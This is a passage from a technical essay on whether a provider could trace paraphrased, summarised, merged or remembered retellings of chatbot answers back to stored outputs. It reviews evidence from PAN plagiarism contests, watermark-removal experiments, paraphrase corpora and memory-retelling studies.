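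Combining embeddings with BM25 seems more promising, because the two make different mistakes. The best recent evidence is in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Competitors searched 100,000 scientific articles for the sources of papers that language models had written by merging two to four of those articles. Adding BM25 to one team's embedding search raised its recall at 10 from 0.43 to 0.61, about the same as the 0.63 another team achieved with BM25 alone.

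The winning team, which also combined the two methods, reached a recall of 0.85. It searched for each sentence of a paper separately and added up the results, using a system tuned on its own practice papers. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, which fits the earlier argument that splitting texts counteracts dilution. However, the organisers had favoured test papers with recoverable traces of their sources, so these figures are probably higher than for an arbitrary set of merged papers. Recall also doesn't take the threshold into account.

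### How machine paraphrases differ from human retellings

All these tests used models instructed or trained to change the words while keeping the content. Embedding models are meant to ignore that kind of change, so the test conditions favoured embedding search.

DIPPER's paraphrases stayed very close to their sources. Even at the heaviest setting, 88% to 98% of them, depending on the model and task, scored above 0.76 on P-SP, the typical score between two human translations of the same paragraph. Someone who paraphrases with the text in view may well change more than DIPPER did.

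Krishna and colleagues had three English teachers and editors compare 60 of DIPPER's paraphrases with the originals. At the setting that changed the most words, without reordering, the reviewers rated 70% as nearly or approximately equivalent. They noticed that DIPPER sometimes left something out and sometimes replaced invented names, such as "Homing Attack", the name of a move. These errors were occasional, whereas a person who summarises a text deliberately leaves most of it out.

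Machine paraphrase also preserves details that people may round off or forget. The organisers of the 2026 PAN task noticed that language models rarely alter numbers when rewording text, and built a simple search program that matches documents by their numbers. The competition's general report, *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), describes the previous year's reworded paragraphs as unrealistic and relatively easy to detect with simple embedding similarity.

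Length is the only difference whose effect the 2023 experiments measured directly. In a store of 2 million book-like outputs, BM25 detected 98.2% of DIPPER's paraphrases at full length and 72.6% when Krishna and colleagues cut the paraphrases in half. Part of this drop probably comes from the word-overlap score used to decide whether BM25's best result counts as a match. A text half as long as its source cannot score above 0.67, even if it takes every word from the source.

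## People rewording a text they can see

A person who paraphrases a text with the source on the screen can keep all of its content. They can check each sentence against the original, look up synonyms and copy the names and numbers. If they want to hide where the text came from, they have a reason to change as much of the wording as possible. In the closest experiment to this case, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether people could remove a watermark.

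### Fourteen writers against a watermark

The watermark depends on which tokens stand next to each other. As the model writes, each token determines a random quarter of the vocabulary, called the green tokens, and the model favours these for the next position. Ordinary text contains about 25% green tokens, and watermarked text contains more. For a text of T tokens, of which s are green, the detector calculates how many standard deviations s is above chance:

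$$z=\frac{s-0.25\,T}{\sqrt{0.25\times0.75\times T}}$$

The researchers used Vicuna, an open chatbot, to answer questions from Explain Like I'm Five in 200 to 300 words. They selected 60 strongly watermarked answers, all with a z-score above 9. Fourteen graduate students in computer science, some of whom spoke English as a second language, then reworded them, one student per answer. The researchers asked them to keep the meaning, length and level of detail, and to spend no more than ten minutes on each text. The students could use a thesaurus but not an AI tool. They knew the aim was to make the watermark undetectable, and the three most successful won $100 gift cards.

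The students' versions scored far above 0.7 on P-SP, the level the researchers took to indicate an expert paraphrase. Yet the students weakened the watermark more than either machine paraphraser, GPT-3.5 or DIPPER. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector needed an average of about 800 tokens of a student's rewording to find the watermark. That is about 500 words, or two answers, so at that rate the detector would often miss the watermark in a single answer.

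These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the wording survived. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a z-score of about 4.3, which at 800 tokens means that 31.5% of the tokens are green, 6.5 points above chance. An original answer of 400 tokens with a z-score of 9 has 44.5% green tokens, or 19.5 points above chance. Two neighbouring tokens contribute to the watermark only while they stay side by side, and any new pair is green a quarter of the time. Since 6.5 is a third of 19.5, the students kept about a third of the neighbouring pairs, and probably fewer, because the originals all scored above 9.

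Changing two thirds of the word pairs had little effect on the P-SP score because P-SP ignores word order and gives synonyms similar embeddings. People can evidently reword a text heavily while embedding similarity stays high, as long as they keep the content. These students had to keep the content and had no reason to lower the similarity. Someone trying to get past stored-output search would have a reason, and leaving out or adding a paragraph would help them more than finding another synonym.

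The students also varied a lot. The detector recognised the watermark in two students' texts after only about 250 tokens, while another student paraphrased so thoroughly that the submitted text was too short for reliable detection. All had volunteered for a task requiring high-quality paraphrases, so they were probably better at it than most people. The experiment also does not show that people outdo the strongest machine rewording, because DIPPER ran at moderate settings of 40 for both word changes and reordering, compared with 60 in the hardest test of stored-output search.

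### What the P-SP scores imply for a search

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested stored-output search in the same paper, using BM25, but only on machine rewordings and on mixtures of model text with other text. They didn't search for the students' versions, so we don't know what share of them a search would have detected.

To be chosen, each of the 60 model answers had to score above 0.6 on P-SP against a human answer to the same question from Reddit. People who had never seen the model's answer therefore scored not very far below the 0.7 that marks an expert paraphrase, so the two may be hard to separate by score. The condition favoured questions on which the person and the model agreed, so the gap is probably wider for most questions. Even in the smallest store that Krishna and colleagues tested, the threshold was above 0.76, so the search would miss a human paraphrase that scored 0.75,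 although that score would count as expert work.

Whether a search would find the students' texts depends on how far above 0.7 they scored and what else is in the store. Under the worked model's assumptions, a paraphrase scoring 0.8 would pass the 0.70 threshold for a store of 15 million unrelated outputs, but not the 0.86 threshold for a store of a trillion.

### People revising without trying to hide anything

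Many people who change a chatbot's text only want to improve it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared human and model revisions of the same essays and found that the humans changed much less.

The essays came from 86 university students, who wrote for or against self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a second draft after getting feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues then gave the first drafts and the feedback to three language models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared how far each revision moved the essay's embedding. The students' revisions moved it a short way in varied directions, while the models' revisions moved it further and mostly in the same direction, into a region with no human essays. They found the same pattern with two embedding models, MiniLM and one of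 Google's.

The vocabulary changed in the same way. The researchers measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word use differs more. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When the models were asked to improve the essay generally, Claude Haiku changed the meaning least, but its revisions still averaged 0.48. Many of GPT-5 mini's were above 0.7.

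The embedding comparison relies on two-dimensional plots, and flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can hide part of a shift. It may hide more of the students' shifts, which went in many directions, than of the models' shifts, which went in a shared direction. The word counts don't have this problem, and they also show that the students changed the text less.

The prompt had a large effect on how much the models changed the essays. The prompt that the paper labels "minimal" told them to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is close to asking for a paraphrase. With that prompt and the expert's feedback, Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted the MiniLM embeddings by 0.31 and GPT-5 mini by 0.29 on the paper's plots. When the prompt asked them to revise only the grammar, the shifts were 0.04 and 0.05.

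The study is evidence against the assumption that human rewording is always harder to match. However, the students were improving their own drafts, so it does not show that people change text less than models when both are trying to disguise a source. In the watermark experiment, people changed more. Someone who corrects a few sentences of a chatbot's answer and hands it in probably still leaves it closer to the stored output than DIPPER would. I expect this is common, although people may edit a chatbot's prose more freely than their own.

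### Are human paraphrases less similar to their sources?

The most direct comparison of human and machine paraphrases seems to support the assumption. *Paraphrase Detection* (Becker, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined seven collections of human paraphrases and five of machine paraphrases, mostly single sentences, and embedded each text with BERT, an early transformer. The average similarity within a pair ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across the human collections, with a mean of 0.90, and from 0.84 to 0.99 across the machine collections, with a mean of 0.94. Becker and colleagues conclude that machine paraphrases are closer in meaning to their originals and easier to detect than human ones.

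However, most of the human collections do not contain rewordings of a text that the writer could see. In the lowest-scoring one, different people described the same photograph. Another consists of similar questions from Quora, and a third of sentences from Twitter news. In all three, people wrote about the same thing without working from each other's text. The collection that most clearly contains rewordings of a visible text is one in which people split complex sentences from Wikipedia and legal documents into simpler ones and rephrased them. Its average similarity is 0.97, as high as in most of the machine collections.

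Two of the collections can be compared more closely because they share some source sentences. People wrote the paraphrases in one, and the language model T5 wrote those in the other. The table compares them. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses paraphrases or wrongly flags other pairs as paraphrases.

| Measure | Human paraphrases | T5 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average BERT similarity of paraphrases | 0.87 | 0.97 |
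| Average BERT similarity of pairs that are not paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F1 using BERT embeddings | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| F1 using shared words, weighted by rarity | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| F1 using shared short sequences (3-grams) | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| F1 using edit distance | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The human paraphrases are less similar to their sources, but so are the pairs that are not paraphrases, and the gap between paraphrases and non-paraphrases is 0.07 in both collections. With BERT embeddings, the human paraphrases were easier to detect. The method that compares short sequences did much worse on them, as did the one that uses edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Both methods depend on exact wording, so their results fit the watermark experiment, where people broke up most of the word pairs but kept the meaning.

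These are judgements of sentence pairs rather than searches, but they show that a lower similarity score alone does not make a paraphrase harder to recognise.

### Copying, light revision and heavy revision

None of this shows how detection changes as one person rewords a text more and more. Paul Clough and Mark Stevenson built a small collection for that purpose, which Bär, Zesch and Gurevych (2012), in *Text Reuse Detection Using a Composition of Text Similarity Measures*, call the Wikipedia Rewrite Corpus. Nineteen computer science students each answered five short questions, such as what dynamic programming is. For three of the questions they worked from a Wikipedia article, changing it to a different degree each time:

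- for a near copy, they pasted text from the article and only chose which parts to use;
- for a light revision, they could substitute synonyms and change the grammar;
- for a heavy revision, they kept the meaning but used "different words and structure", according to the instructions quoted in *Proposal and study of statistical features for string similarity computation and classification* (2026).

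They answered the other two questions from lecture notes or textbooks, without looking at Wikipedia. These answers show how similar two texts are just because they answer the same question.

One source sentence describes how PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, "assigns a numerical weighting to each element of a hyperlinked set of documents". An invented example of a light revision could be "gives a numerical weight to every element of a hyperlinked set of documents". A student actually changed more, writing that Google uses the algorithm "to designate every aspect of a set of hyperlinked documents with a numerical weighting" and moving the rest of the source sentence into a second one.

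The student's two sentences contain 29 different words, of which 21 also occur in the source sentence, including "PageRank", "hyperlinked" and "weighting". But only 3 of their 36 three-word sequences occur in the source. A program that looks for copied phrases would find very little, while BM25 could still match the rare words. The student also introduced a small error, since an "aspect" of a set of documents is not the same as an element of it.

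Bär and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the answers into the four groups using measures of content, structure and style. It got 84% right.

| How the student wrote the answer | Number of answers | Sorted into the correct group | Judged independent of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 19 | 15 | 2 |
| Light revision | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| Heavy revision | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Without the article | 38 | 37 | 37 |

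The classifier recognised every revision, light or heavy, as derived from the article. The two answers it missed were near copies, perhaps because those students copied parts of the article missing from the comparison text. The classifier wrongly flagged one of the 38 independent answers, or 2.6%, more than the 1% that Krishna and colleagues allowed.

This task was much easier than a search because the classifier always had the right article to compare with and had been trained on other answers to the same five questions. The classifier also depended heavily on wording. The best single measure, the share of an answer's two-word sequences that occur in the source, sorted 75% of the answers correctly. Explicit Semantic Analysis, an older way of representing meaning as a list of numbers, sorted only 47% correctly, compared with 40% for putting every answer in the largest group.

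Modern embedding models are much better than Explicit Semantic Analysis, but they would face the same difficulty. A revision differs from an independent answer to the same question mostly in its details and wording, and developers train embedding models to give little weight to wording.

Comparing the texts sentence by sentence may help a little. *Methods for Detecting Paraphrase Plagiarism* (2017) reports a score of 89.7% on the same collection with this approach, compared with 86.1% for a program that looks for shared runs of words. The researchers adjusted their settings to work on both this collection and another, so the improvement might be smaller on new texts.

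### Other collections of human rewording

The 2015 PAN competition invited teams to submit collections of reused text, and some teams asked people to do the rewording. For *The short stories corpus*, Alvi, Stevenson and Clough assembled 200 pairs of texts from the Grimm fairy tales, including 50 for story retelling. In *Evaluation of Text Reuse Corpora for Text Alignment Task of plagiarism Detection*, Zarrabi, Rafiei and colleagues (2015) reviewed this collection and four others, checking twenty passages from each by hand.

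The heaviest rewording was in Cheema15, a collection of 123 simulated plagiarism cases averaging about 500 characters, which had the most passages with more than 40% of the words changed. Replacements made up 70% of the changes, deletions 20% and additions 10%. In all five collections, though, more than half of the passages that Zarrabi and colleagues checked kept over 65% of the keywords. This again suggests that people can replace much of the wording and still keep the subject terms. The review measured only the rewording, not whether a search could find the sources.

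The closest example of rewording in ordinary work is METER, a collection that pairs news agency reports with British newspaper stories. Some of the stories were based on the agency's report and others were written independently. Bär and colleagues tested whether individual similarity measures could tell the two apart. Always guessing that the journalist had used the report would have been right 71.5% of the time. Explicit Semantic Analysis was right 71.1% of the time, and the best single measures reached only 75.5%. The journalists had no need to disguise anything, but an independent story about the same court case contains many of the same facts, so similarity to the agency's report is weak evidence that the journalist used it.

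## Summaries and texts merged from several sources

Summaries and merged texts usually keep less of a source than paraphrases do. Most of the evidence on how this affects a search comes from PAN's plagiarism-detection contests. Language models wrote the test texts for the recent contests. The best human-written set of test texts dates from 2012, and none of the programs tested on it used embeddings.

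### Summarised passages

In 2013 and 2014, programs entered in the PAN plagiarism detection competition had to find every passage that one document in a pair had reused from the other. *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2014) compared all 29 programs submitted since 2012 on the same 5,185 pairs. Some of the reused passages were exact copies, while others had been randomly altered or summarized.

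The main score runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of flagged text that was reused) with recall (the share of reused text that the program flagged). The score drops if the program reports one passage in several pieces.

| Program | Copies | Random alterations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall (Sanchez-Perez) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Best on summaries (Glinos) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
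| PAN's baseline | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Only four of the 29 programs scored above 0.5 on summaries. The two best programs of 2014 treated summaries as a special case. Sanchez-Perez's program compared sentences by their words, giving rare words more weight, and switched to looser settings when the source passage was more than three times as long as the suspect one. Glinos's program looked for clusters of the document's most frequent long words, which mostly relate to its subject.

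The low scores came from missed text, not false alarms. When Sanchez-Perez's program flagged text in the summary cases, it was right 99.9% of the time, but its recall was only 41%. The low recall probably makes the task look harder than it is, because the measure counts the characters of the source passage as well as those of the summary. A program that recognises a summary but links it to only three sentences of a long source passage gets a low recall, even though that result would satisfy an investigator.

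It is also unclear whether people or the summarising programs of the time wrote the summaries. Potthast and colleagues report that they assembled the document pairs automatically, and PAN's *Text Alignment 2013* (2013) describes the text as automatically disguised, but neither source specifies who or what wrote the summaries. I would therefore not count these scores as evidence about human retelling. The scores may also be somewhat too high for the 2014 programs, whose developers could have obtained the test data from the year before.

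### Essays that people merged from web pages

People certainly wrote the texts in the other part of the 2014 contest. For each essay, PAN had given one of 27 writers a topic and asked them to find web pages on it with a search engine and reuse text from those pages. The writers produced 297 essays, averaging 5,700 words. For 99 of these essays, the competing programs had to find the source pages in a collection of about half a billion English pages by sending keywords or phrases to a search engine.

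On average, the 14 programs tested found between 15% and 59% of an essay's sources. The program that found 59% downloaded more than 5,000 pages per essay, about 1% of which were sources. One of the two programs with the best balance between finding sources and avoiding other pages found 48% and downloaded about 14 pages per essay, more than half of which were sources.

Together, the programs found 85% of the sources, including every source for 48 of the 99 essays. So the merged essays usually contained enough of their sources' vocabulary for some query to find those sources, but no single program chose all the right queries. A provider that searches its own store can submit the whole essay, sentence by sentence, instead of guessing at keywords.

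This test comes closest to a person merging several chatbot answers, but the writers reused text from their sources and did not need to retell it in their own words. They had also found those sources with one of the two search engines available to the programs, which may have made the sources easier to find again.

### Copied text in a longer document

The simplest merged texts contain a passage copied from elsewhere. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested stored-output search on documents of about 1,000 tokens, with either 25% or 10% copied word for word from a stored output, in one piece or three. The hardest case had three copied fragments of about 33 tokens each. A program assembled these documents without rewording anything.

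The BM25 search matched or beat the watermark on machine paraphrases, but the watermark did better on the mixed documents at false positive rates below 10%. As the researchers submitted more of each document, the search improved more slowly than the watermark detector and eventually got worse, because the copied share shrank, which lowered the overall similarity to the stored output. The worked model predicts that embedding similarity falls for the same reason.

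One version of the watermark detector avoids this problem by scoring every continuous stretch of the document and keeping the highest score, so the surrounding text hardly matters. The equivalent for stored-output search is to submit short passages separately.

The test also made the search fairly easy, because the surrounding text was another model-written continuation of the same prompt and would already resemble the stored output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe this as probably too generous. The rest of a student's essay would usually be less similar to the output, so the total score would be lower.

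### Reworded paragraphs in someone else's article

In PAN's 2025 contest, described earlier, language models reworded paragraphs from one scientific article and inserted them into another. The reused share was between 20% and 100% of an article's paragraphs, so the reused text was diluted much less than when it makes up a tenth of a document.

The organisers also included paragraphs that a model had reworded without taking anything from the other article, so flagging one of these was a false positive. Greiner-Petter and colleagues report that two of the three embedding baselines flagged these paragraphs more often than the reused ones, and the Llama baseline did so twice as often.

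The likely cause is that the organisers paired each article with the most similar one they could find, so almost any paragraph in one had a fairly close counterpart in the other. The competitors' own programs flagged paragraphs that had not been reused less often than those that had, so the problem depends on the embedding model and the settings. But a provider would face the same conditions with every popular essay question.

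The organisers then ran the programs on an older PAN dataset, dated 2015 in their abstract and 2012 in their results table. Recall for the best embedding model, Linq, fell from 0.83 to 0.42, partly because the program compared whole paragraphs, while the reused passages in PAN's older contests were sometimes a sentence or less. The program also reported each passage it found about eight times. A word-matching program from 2012 had lower recall on the old data, at 0.24, but its precision was 0.93, compared with 0.44 for Linq.

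The older passages predate modern language models, and the organisers don't explain who or what reworded them. The drop therefore shows that settings chosen on one kind of rewriting can fail on another, but it doesn't show that human rewriting caused the failure. A provider that tuned its search on machine paraphrases would risk a similar failure on other kinds of rewriting.

### Papers that models merged from several sources

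Each paper in the 2026 contest merged two to four scientific articles. The organisers chose articles on related subjects but excluded near-duplicates.

The models merged the articles in steps. A model first combined the abstracts of two articles, cut the result to about a third of its length, and wrote a full paper from the shortened abstract and both articles. To add a third article, it repeated the process with that article and the new paper. It had instructions not to copy large chunks. Material from the first two articles could therefore go through two or three rounds of selection and rewording.

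In *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), Guo, Xie and colleagues compared several ways of searching for the sources. They used all 200 test papers and 86,822 candidate articles, fewer than the 100,000 the organisers mention.

| Search method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole paper | 52% | 74% |
| BM25, one sentence at a time | 60% | 86% |
| BGE-M3 embeddings, whole paper | 52% | 76% |
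| BGE-M3 embeddings, one sentence at a time | 73% | 91% |
| Linq embeddings, one sentence at a time | 84% | 95% |

Splitting the suspect paper into sentences made the largest difference for embeddings. Both BGE-M3 searches used at most eight chunks of 768 words from each candidate article. They differed only in how they split the suspect paper. The "whole paper" version used at most three pieces of about 2,000 words, while the other embedded every sentence. An article's score was its best match with any piece or sentence, so one recognisable sentence was enough for a high score.

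Many chatbot answers are shorter than 768 words, so a provider might store each one as a single embedding and still get much of this benefit by splitting the texts people submit. The contest did not measure how many false positives this splitting would cause. Competitors knew from PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026) that every paper had at least two sources, so no program had to decide whether a source existed. The organisers' original plan, in *Overview of PAN 2026*, included authentic papers with no source in the collection, which would have shown how often a single sentence in an honest paper happens to match something.

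#### Finding one source and finding all of them

Merging seems to make some sources much harder to find than others. The whole-paper BGE-M3 search left 48% of the sources out of its first ten results, but it usually ranked at least one true source near the top. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.76, on a measure that would be 1 if a true source always came first and 0.5 if the first true source always came second.

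Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that when a model had merged three articles into one paper, most contest teams' programs often retrieved the last article merged but neither of the first two. The winning program, which searched by sentence, did not have this problem. The first two articles had evidently left recognisable sentences in the paper, even though they had little influence on it as a whole.

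This is partly good news for stored-output search, because a provider that only wants to know whether a text derives from its model needs just one match. Identifying every output behind the text is much harder. If a person merges chatbot answers with books and websites, the result may most closely resemble a source that the provider never stored.

#### When the model chose what to use

The organisers selected the 200 papers because they contained recoverable traces of their sources. They also made a second set without selecting for such traces. For each paper in this set, the model GPT-OSS received three complete articles in one prompt and wrote at least 3,500 words from them. This produced 543 usable papers.

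On this set, the simple whole-paper searches found about the same share of sources in their first ten results as before (55% for BM25 and 53% for Linq). But the first true source ranked much lower, with mean reciprocal rank falling from 0.83 to 0.57 for BM25 and from 0.70 to 0.56 for Linq. The organisers explain that the model was free to ignore some of the articles and invent material, so the papers varied more in difficulty. The two sets also differ in the models that wrote them and the number of sources, so the model's selection of articles may not explain the whole change.

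Even the selected set contained a paper for which no program found a source. The paper was about digital health tools and mental well-being, while its supposed sources were about turning stories into videos and about a type of image-recognition model. The organisers concluded that the model had made the paper up. I would not call this a failure of the search. If a person asks a chatbot for help and then writes about something else, the stored chatbot text is a source only in that it came first.

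People also choose what to use when they merge sources, so the unselected set may be the better guide to text that people merge. But they choose for different reasons, and no one has tested whether they keep more or less of each source than GPT-OSS did.

### Measuring how much a source helps to predict a text

The main difficulty in all these tests is that two texts can be similar because they share a subject. Guo and colleagues propose a measure that tries to separate this from reuse. It compares how well a language model predicts the suspect text with and without being given the candidate source.

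A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Its negative logarithm is the text's description length, which is the length of the shortest code for the text under that model. A predictable text has a short description. Guo and colleagues calculate this length for the suspect text P twice, with and without the candidate source S in front of it, and take the difference:

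$$D(P\leftarrow S)=\ln\frac{p(P\mid S)}{p(P)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p(p_t\mid S,\,p_{<t})}{p(p_t\mid p_{<t})}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in P, p_t is the token at position t, and p_{<t} is all the tokens before it. The result is the source-conditioned description-length gain.

Suppose the model gives the word "tungsten" in an essay a probability of 0.001, but 0.1 when given the candidate source. The gain for that word is ln(100), or about 4.6. If the next word, "and", has a probability of 0.5 with or without the source, its gain is 0. Some gains are negative, because a source on the wrong subject can lower the probability of the actual word.

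To compare texts of different lengths, Guo and colleagues average the gains over either all tokens or only those with the largest gains. The second option counteracts dilution, because a passage derived from the source can produce a high score even if the rest of the essay is unrelated.

The measure has two advantages over cosine similarity. Common knowledge should add little to the score, because the model can predict it without the source. A reworded fact can still raise the score if reading the source makes the new words more likely. The first advantage may be smaller for stored-output search, where a language model wrote the source. Another model can already predict much of a typical chatbot answer, so seeing the answer may not improve its predictions much, even when a person did use it. Guo and colleagues did not test this case.

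#### Does the gain come from the source?

The researchers first checked that the gain depends on the source itself and not just on having more text. They took 300 pairs from the 2025 contest and replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the relevant source passage with unrelated news text of the same length. With three language models, the average gain on reused text was about 0.16 or 0.17 per token higher when the passage was fully intact than when it was fully replaced. On text that did not come from the source, the difference was only 0.01 to 0.02.

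They then tested whether the measure separates article pairs with reused text from unrelated pairs, using 6,791 pairs from the same contest. In 4,777 of them, a model had reworded paragraphs from one article for use in the other. The table includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with reuse scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

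| Method | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.71 | 95% | 76% |
| Linq embeddings, cosine similarity | 0.79 | 95% | 66% |
| Shared character sequences | 0.85 | 96% | 39% |
| Average gain, using Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 97% | 20% |

The gain and the shared character sequences both did much better than cosine similarity, but the embedding method was weak. The researchers split each article into chunks of up to 4,096 tokens, embedded these and averaged the results, which dilutes a reused paragraph as in the worked model. They left sentence-level embeddings out of this comparison, although those did far better than whole-paper embeddings in the 2026 search. The true advantage over a good embedding system is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 0.94 and 0.79.

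A false positive rate of 20% is also far too high for an automatic check. The pairs without reuse were hard to classify, but so are the rival answers in a provider's store.

Asking a language model whether one article plagiarised the other did not work. Llama 3 8B classified more than 99% of the pairs without reuse as plagiarism with each of the four prompts tested. A current model would very likely do better than this small one from 2024. Still, a provider that wants a model to read the leading candidates, as I suggested earlier, should measure its false positives before relying on its answers.

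#### Reordering the results of a search

Calculating the gain for every stored text would be far too slow, so Guo and colleagues calculated it only for the first 1,000 results of an ordinary search, then reordered those results. They weighted the gain at three quarters and the original score at one quarter. They averaged only the top 2% of token gains.

Reordering the results of the best first search, which combined BM25 with two kinds of embedding search, raised recall at 10 from 86% to 90%. With a simpler combination of the same three searches, reordering raised it from 77% to 87%. Mean reciprocal rank reached 0.99 in both cases, so a true source was almost always the first result. The researchers chose their settings using 160 of the 200 papers, so results on new papers might be slightly lower.

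Reordering cannot recover a source that the first search missed. Here the first 1,000 results included between 98% and 99% of the sources, so this hardly mattered. But 1,000 results are more than 1% of this collection, and would be only one in a million in a store of a billion outputs. In a store that large, a popular question could easily have more than 1,000 answers that resemble an essay more closely than its true source does.

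The amount of computation depends strongly on the length of the texts. Each comparison used up to 32,768 tokens of source and suspect text, so checking one scientific paper could require processing about 33 million tokens. If the essay and each stored output were 500 tokens long, the total would be about one million, which a provider could reasonably process for a disputed case but perhaps not for every submission.

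### Shared topic or shared source

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the gain can distinguish reuse from a shared topic. They took 8,000 pairs of news articles on the same topic or event and treated all the pairs as independent. They used 6,400 pairs for training and tested the methods on the other 1,600. People presumably wrote most of these articles, but not as retellings of one another.

The table shows how often each method wrongly flagged a news pair, assuming all the pairs were independent. It also shows each method's F1 on the scientific pairs from the previous test, at the same threshold.

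| Method | News pairs flagged | F1 on scientific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.1% | 0.84 |
| Shared four-word sequences | 31.6% | 0.90 |
| Average gain | 62.9% | 0.89 |
| Share of tokens with a positive gain | 8.7% | 0.84 |
| Calibrated gain | 0.125% | 0.83 |

The plain average gain was nearly as bad as BM25, which makes sense because an article about a flood helps a model predict the names and places in any other article about the same flood. The calibrated version, a small classifier that combines the average gain, the median gain and the share of tokens with a positive gain, flagged only two of the 1,600 pairs. The researchers did not report a result for embedding cosine, so the test does not show how often embeddings would make this mistake.

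I am sceptical of the 0.125% figure. All the news pairs in the classifier's training data were labelled as independent, and every example of reuse was scientific, so the classifier could have learned, at least in part, to recognise news. Its results on the scientific pairs support this suspicion. The test set had 955 pairs with reuse and 404 without, so a precision of 0.826 and a recall of 0.828 imply that it wrongly flagged about 41% of the pairs without reuse. The same calculation gives about 13% for the plain average, so calibration roughly tripled false positives on science while almost eliminating them on news.

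The labels are also uncertain. Newspapers often use the same agency report, and nobody checked whether one article in a pair had borrowed from the other or from a common source. For this reason, Guo and colleagues call the percentages a proxy. Some of the pairs that share four-word sequences may be cases of reuse, which a method that flags almost nothing would miss.

A fairer test would include both reuse and independent writing within the same kind of text, such as essays on one question by students who had read a particular chatbot answer and students who had not. It would also need several stored answers to that question. If the store holds 50 nearly identical answers, each will make the essay almost equally easy to predict, and the gain will be no better than cosine similarity at showing which one the student read.

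## What people keep and change when they retell from memory

Someone who retells a text from memory cannot check a name or a number, and has to fill the gaps. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. They shortened it and changed the parts they found strange, and in one version the ghosts became a tribe called "ghosts". Psychologists have since run similar experiments, counting the words, ideas or events that a retelling keeps. None of the experiments below involved a search, so any conclusions drawn from them about stored-output search are inferences.

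### Chains of three people

Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, used 116 stories that people had written for an earlier study. The originals were about 120 to 160 words long and ranged from happy to sad. Another 348 people had retold them in chains of three. The first person in each chain read the original, and the next two each read only the previous person's version. They had to read for at least 40 seconds and then write the story in their own words without looking at the text. Breithaupt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same stories and instructions, using different accounts so that it had no access to earlier versions.

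One study compared human and ChatGPT retellings using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. An exact synonym doesn't count as a new concept, but replacing "grandchild" with "grandson" does. At every step, between 55% and 60% of the concepts in a human retelling were absent from the version the person had just read. People also shortened the story at each step. ChatGPT condensed it sharply the first time and then changed little except to swap in synonyms.

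If 40% to 45% of the concepts carry over at each step, and all are equally likely to survive, 6% to 9% of those in the third retelling would come from the original. The real share is probably higher, because people tend to keep what is central to a story.

One of the originals describes a lonely older man whose wife is often away, looking after a grandchild in another town. Whenever his neighbours are in their yard, he comes over to talk about politics, and they make the excuse that they have work to do. He then goes home and watches from the window for his next chance.

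The first person kept the man's poor health and loneliness but reduced the neighbours to a confused remark about political views. The second left out the neighbours, said the grandson was ill, and had the man and his wife argue about politics so much that she preferred to be with the grandson. The third made the wife the main character, a woman who looks after two sick relatives and fights with one of them, though nothing in the original suggests such a quarrel.

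The last human version has 56 words, down from 147 in the original. ChatGPT's last version has only 51, but it still includes the man alone, the neighbours too busy to talk, and the window. The human version shares words such as "wife", "husband", "town" and "politics" with the original, but these are far too common for BM25 to pick out one story among millions. An embedding search would probably find many other stories about families under strain.

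Readers' ratings of how happy or sad the stories were hardly changed along the chains, whether people or ChatGPT did the retelling. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports a similar result for surprise, using 21 story variants in chains of three people. The level of surprise stayed about the same even when the facts changed. This stability is of little use to a provider, because a large store would contain many equally sad stories.

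People were also less likely to keep words that are usually learned later in life, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and length. ChatGPT showed no such tendency. Technical terms are mostly learned late, so retelling from memory may remove some of the words that BM25 relies on most. This is a guess, because the study used everyday stories with few technical terms.

Breithaupt and colleagues did not compute embeddings, but the dilution formula gives a rough estimate of how similar the first retelling was to its source. If 42% of the retelling came straight from the source and the rest had a cosine of 0.3 with it, the whole retelling would have a cosine of 0.73 with the source. Many of the new concepts describe the same events in other words, so the true figure may well be higher.

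The experiment differs from the real case because people wrote the originals and others retold them almost immediately. The ChatGPT results are also out of date. According to *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), text becomes more distorted in longer chains of language models, although strict prompts and less random output limit the distortion. Two other studies ran longer chains in which models did all the retelling, with 50 steps in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) and 100 in *Lost Before Translation* (2026).

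### How much of a longer story people write down

A chatbot's answer is often longer than 150 words. In *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024) tested people's memory of eight stories of personal experience, ranging from about 140 to 1,470 words. They divided each story into clauses, the smallest pieces with a function in the story, and counted 18 to 130 per story. The text scrolled across the screen once, so nobody could reread it. For most stories, about 100 people then wrote down as much as they could remember.

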